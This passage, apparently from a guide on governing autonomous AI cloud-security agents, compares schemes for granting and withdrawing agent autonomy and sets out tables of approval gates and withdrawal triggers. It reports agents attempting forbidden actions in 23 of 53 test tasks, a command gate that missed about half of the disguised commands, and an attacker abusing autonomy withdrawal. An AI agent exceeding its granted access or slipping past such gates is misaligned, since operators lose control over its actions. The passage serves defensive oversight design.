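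Their formula allows promotion only if the correction rate is lower than it was three periods earlier, so an agent that never needed correcting could never be promoted. Their small demonstration measured the quality of written answers and did not promote or demote any agents.

*From Reactive to Autonomous* (Malik, 2026), a second paper about the network-repair agents at Microsoft Azure, provides the only evidence from production. The company first had the agents recommend repairs, and 94% of their recommendations were accurate. It then let them act alone on 12 categories of incident, starting with frequent and simple ones, and expanded to 47 categories in six months. Malik reports no serious incident caused by the agents.

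| Scheme | What widens autonomy | What withdraws it | What has been tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Khan and Kumar K S | Measurements meet a target | Measurements worsen | Record-keeping, on one developer's sessions |
| *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* | New evidence applies, up to a fixed ceiling | Evidence stops applying | Widening and withdrawal, in simulated trading |
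| Weber and Taneja | Few corrections, and a person agrees | Corrections increase | Scoring of written answers |
| Taneja and Weber | A run of clean approvals | A rejection resets the count | Blocking of forbidden commands |
| Malik | Good results in one category of incident | Not measured | Widening, in production |

In the blocking test, an agent following published instructions attempted a forbidden action in 23 of 53 tasks, and Taneja and Weber's gate stopped all 23. When Taneja and Weber disguised commands, the gate recognised only about half of them. Both work for the company that makes the gate. Nobody has yet shown that automatic withdrawal prevents outages or breaches in a working cloud system. There is still a good case for it, because it has few drawbacks and mostly returns decisions to people.

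### Choosing a withdrawal trigger

The number of errors that triggers withdrawal of autonomy has to allow for chance. Suppose a company accepts a 1% error rate and its agent makes 200 repairs a quarter. An agent that meets this standard will average two errors a quarter. If two errors trigger withdrawal, it will lose its autonomy in about 59% of quarters despite performing as agreed. A trigger of five errors lowers that to about 5%. If the true error rate rises to 3%, the agent will reach the five-error trigger in about 71% of quarters.

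A company can count errors before withdrawing autonomy when the errors are small and reversible. If a single event shows that a limit has failed, such as an agent reading a secret it should not have been able to access, the company should suspend the agent and investigate.

An attacker might exploit automatic withdrawal of autonomy by causing false errors until the agent has to wait for approval, then using a stolen key while it waits. An agent that loses permission to make lasting repairs should therefore not automatically lose permission to apply narrow containment, unless the containment itself went wrong.

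### A worked table for six kinds of action

The table below uses Zeltser's levels and applies to production at an invented company with a website, a payment service and engineers on call. An asterisk marks a level that reasonable organisations would set differently. A real table would also name the person in each role and give each row an expiry date no more than a year away.

| Action | Evidence required | Level | Gate | Accountable person | Withdraw autonomy if |
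|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read | Tests show the agent can't reach secrets or outside websites | Independent | None; someone audits the logs monthly | Head of cloud security | It reads anything outside its grant |
| Explain or rank | The agent agrees with people who judged 60 findings without seeing its answers | Conditional* | A person approves closing a finding | Manager of the security queue | A weekly sample of low-ranked findings contains a dangerous one |
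| Propose a change | Proposals pass a second scanner and produce a valid plan | Advisory | A colleague reviews and merges | Owner of the code | Reviewers reject a fifth of proposals, or can't keep up |
| Apply a reversible change | 60 clean repairs of this kind, a tested undo, and automatic checks | Conditional* | A person approves if a check can't run | Manager of the affected service | It causes one serious outage, or five small errors in a quarter |
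| Change permissions or credentials | A test of each change, and the owner's answer about rare uses | Supervised* | A person approves every change | Manager of access control | It makes an unapproved change, or tries to widen its own access |
| Delete | No record is sufficient | Advisory* | A person deletes, after a waiting period | Owner of the data | It attempts a deletion |

The agent gets the most freedom to read configurations, provided it can't reach secrets or send data out, because approving every query would waste people's time and prevent little harm. It gets less freedom to rank findings, because people may never look at one at the bottom of a long queue.

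Sixty clean repairs can be enough to allow unsupervised changes if separate automatic checks back up the tool. After 60 clean repairs, the failure rate could still be 5%, but if the checks catch and undo nine out of ten bad repairs, lasting failures should stay below about 0.5%. The company has to plant bad repairs to measure how many its checks catch, and it should still work in stages. Most companies will reach safe autonomy faster by improving their checks than by waiting for 3,000 clean repairs.

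Permission changes still need approval because their side effects can take a year to appear. Taneja and Weber would never let an agent earn autonomy over permissions, secrets or destructive commands, since a clean record doesn't make an irreversible action reversible. Zeltser is less strict, and one sample row would let an agent delete old firewall rules on its own after two clean quarters. Both positions are defensible for firewall rules, which a team can restore from a saved copy, but Taneja and Weber's is safer for customer data.

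### The three findings

| Finding and action | Evidence required | Level | Gate | Accountable person | Withdraw autonomy if |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public bucket: make it private | A current list of buckets meant to be public, plus the evidence for any reversible change | Conditional* | The owner decides if the list has no clear answer | Manager of the website | Website files disappear, or the list is 90 days out of date |
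| Broad access policy: narrow it | A year of usage logs, a simulator test, and the owner's statement about rare jobs | Advisory | The owner's team and a security engineer review the pull request | Manager of the team that runs the program | A job fails because the agent missed a permission it needed |
| Leaked key: restrict it | A rehearsal with a spare key and a copy of the payment service | Conditional* | None beforehand; the agent alerts the engineer on call | Head of payments | The restriction blocks genuine payments |
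| Leaked key: disable it | The service works with a new key, and the old one has no other legitimate use | Supervised* | The engineer on call approves | Head of payments | It disables a key without approval |

The tool gets more autonomy to repair the bucket than the policy because automatic checks can show at once whether the bucket repair worked and the website still loads. A shop that earns all its money through its website might keep bucket repairs at Supervised. A hospital might accept some broken pages in order to block access to exposed patient records immediately.

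The policy stays at Advisory no matter how well the agent drafts, because waiting a day for the owner's review adds little risk unless an intruder is already using the identity.

The key has two rows because restricting it is only containment, while disabling it can stop payments. Restricting the key is an exception to the general rule on permissions because the agent can only trigger a prewritten change. A bank might let the agent disable any key with access to customer accounts and accept the lost payments. A small shop with a low-value key might prefer to wait for an engineer. The head of payments should make this choice in advance, using the comparison of expected losses.

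### A small team without reviewers

A company with two engineers can't copy these tables. If the engineer who runs the agent also approves its changes between customer calls, the approval step adds little protection. Such a team should remove as many decisions as it can and give the agent less autonomy where nobody can check its work.

The simplest step is to keep the public website in its own account and block public access to storage everywhere else. A public bucket outside the website account is then always a mistake, so a fixed rule can prevent it without relying on an AI tool's judgement. The tool can read settings, explain findings and draft repairs, but its credentials should not let it change permissions or delete anything in production.

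When a repair needs a second opinion, one engineer can request the change and review it on a different day. This is weaker than review by a colleague, but it lets the engineer decide without the hurry of the original task. If the team can review only a few proposals a week, it should limit itself to that number and leave low-risk findings open. For the highest-stakes decisions, such as a new access policy for the payment service, an hour of an outside consultant's time may cost little compared with an outage.

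A leaked key is the hardest case because nobody may be awake to respond. The team can prepare one restriction for each important key, rehearse it, and let a fixed script apply it automatically. If the team can't prepare a safe restriction for a key, it should decide in advance whether the script disables the key or leaves it working until morning. Disabling is usually better for a key that opens customer records.

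A small team will also take years to build a useful track record. Other companies' results can help it choose a tool, but they are only a rough substitute because they come from different systems. The team should put a quarterly expiry date for the agent's autonomy in both engineers' calendars and let it lapse if neither has time to review what the agent did.
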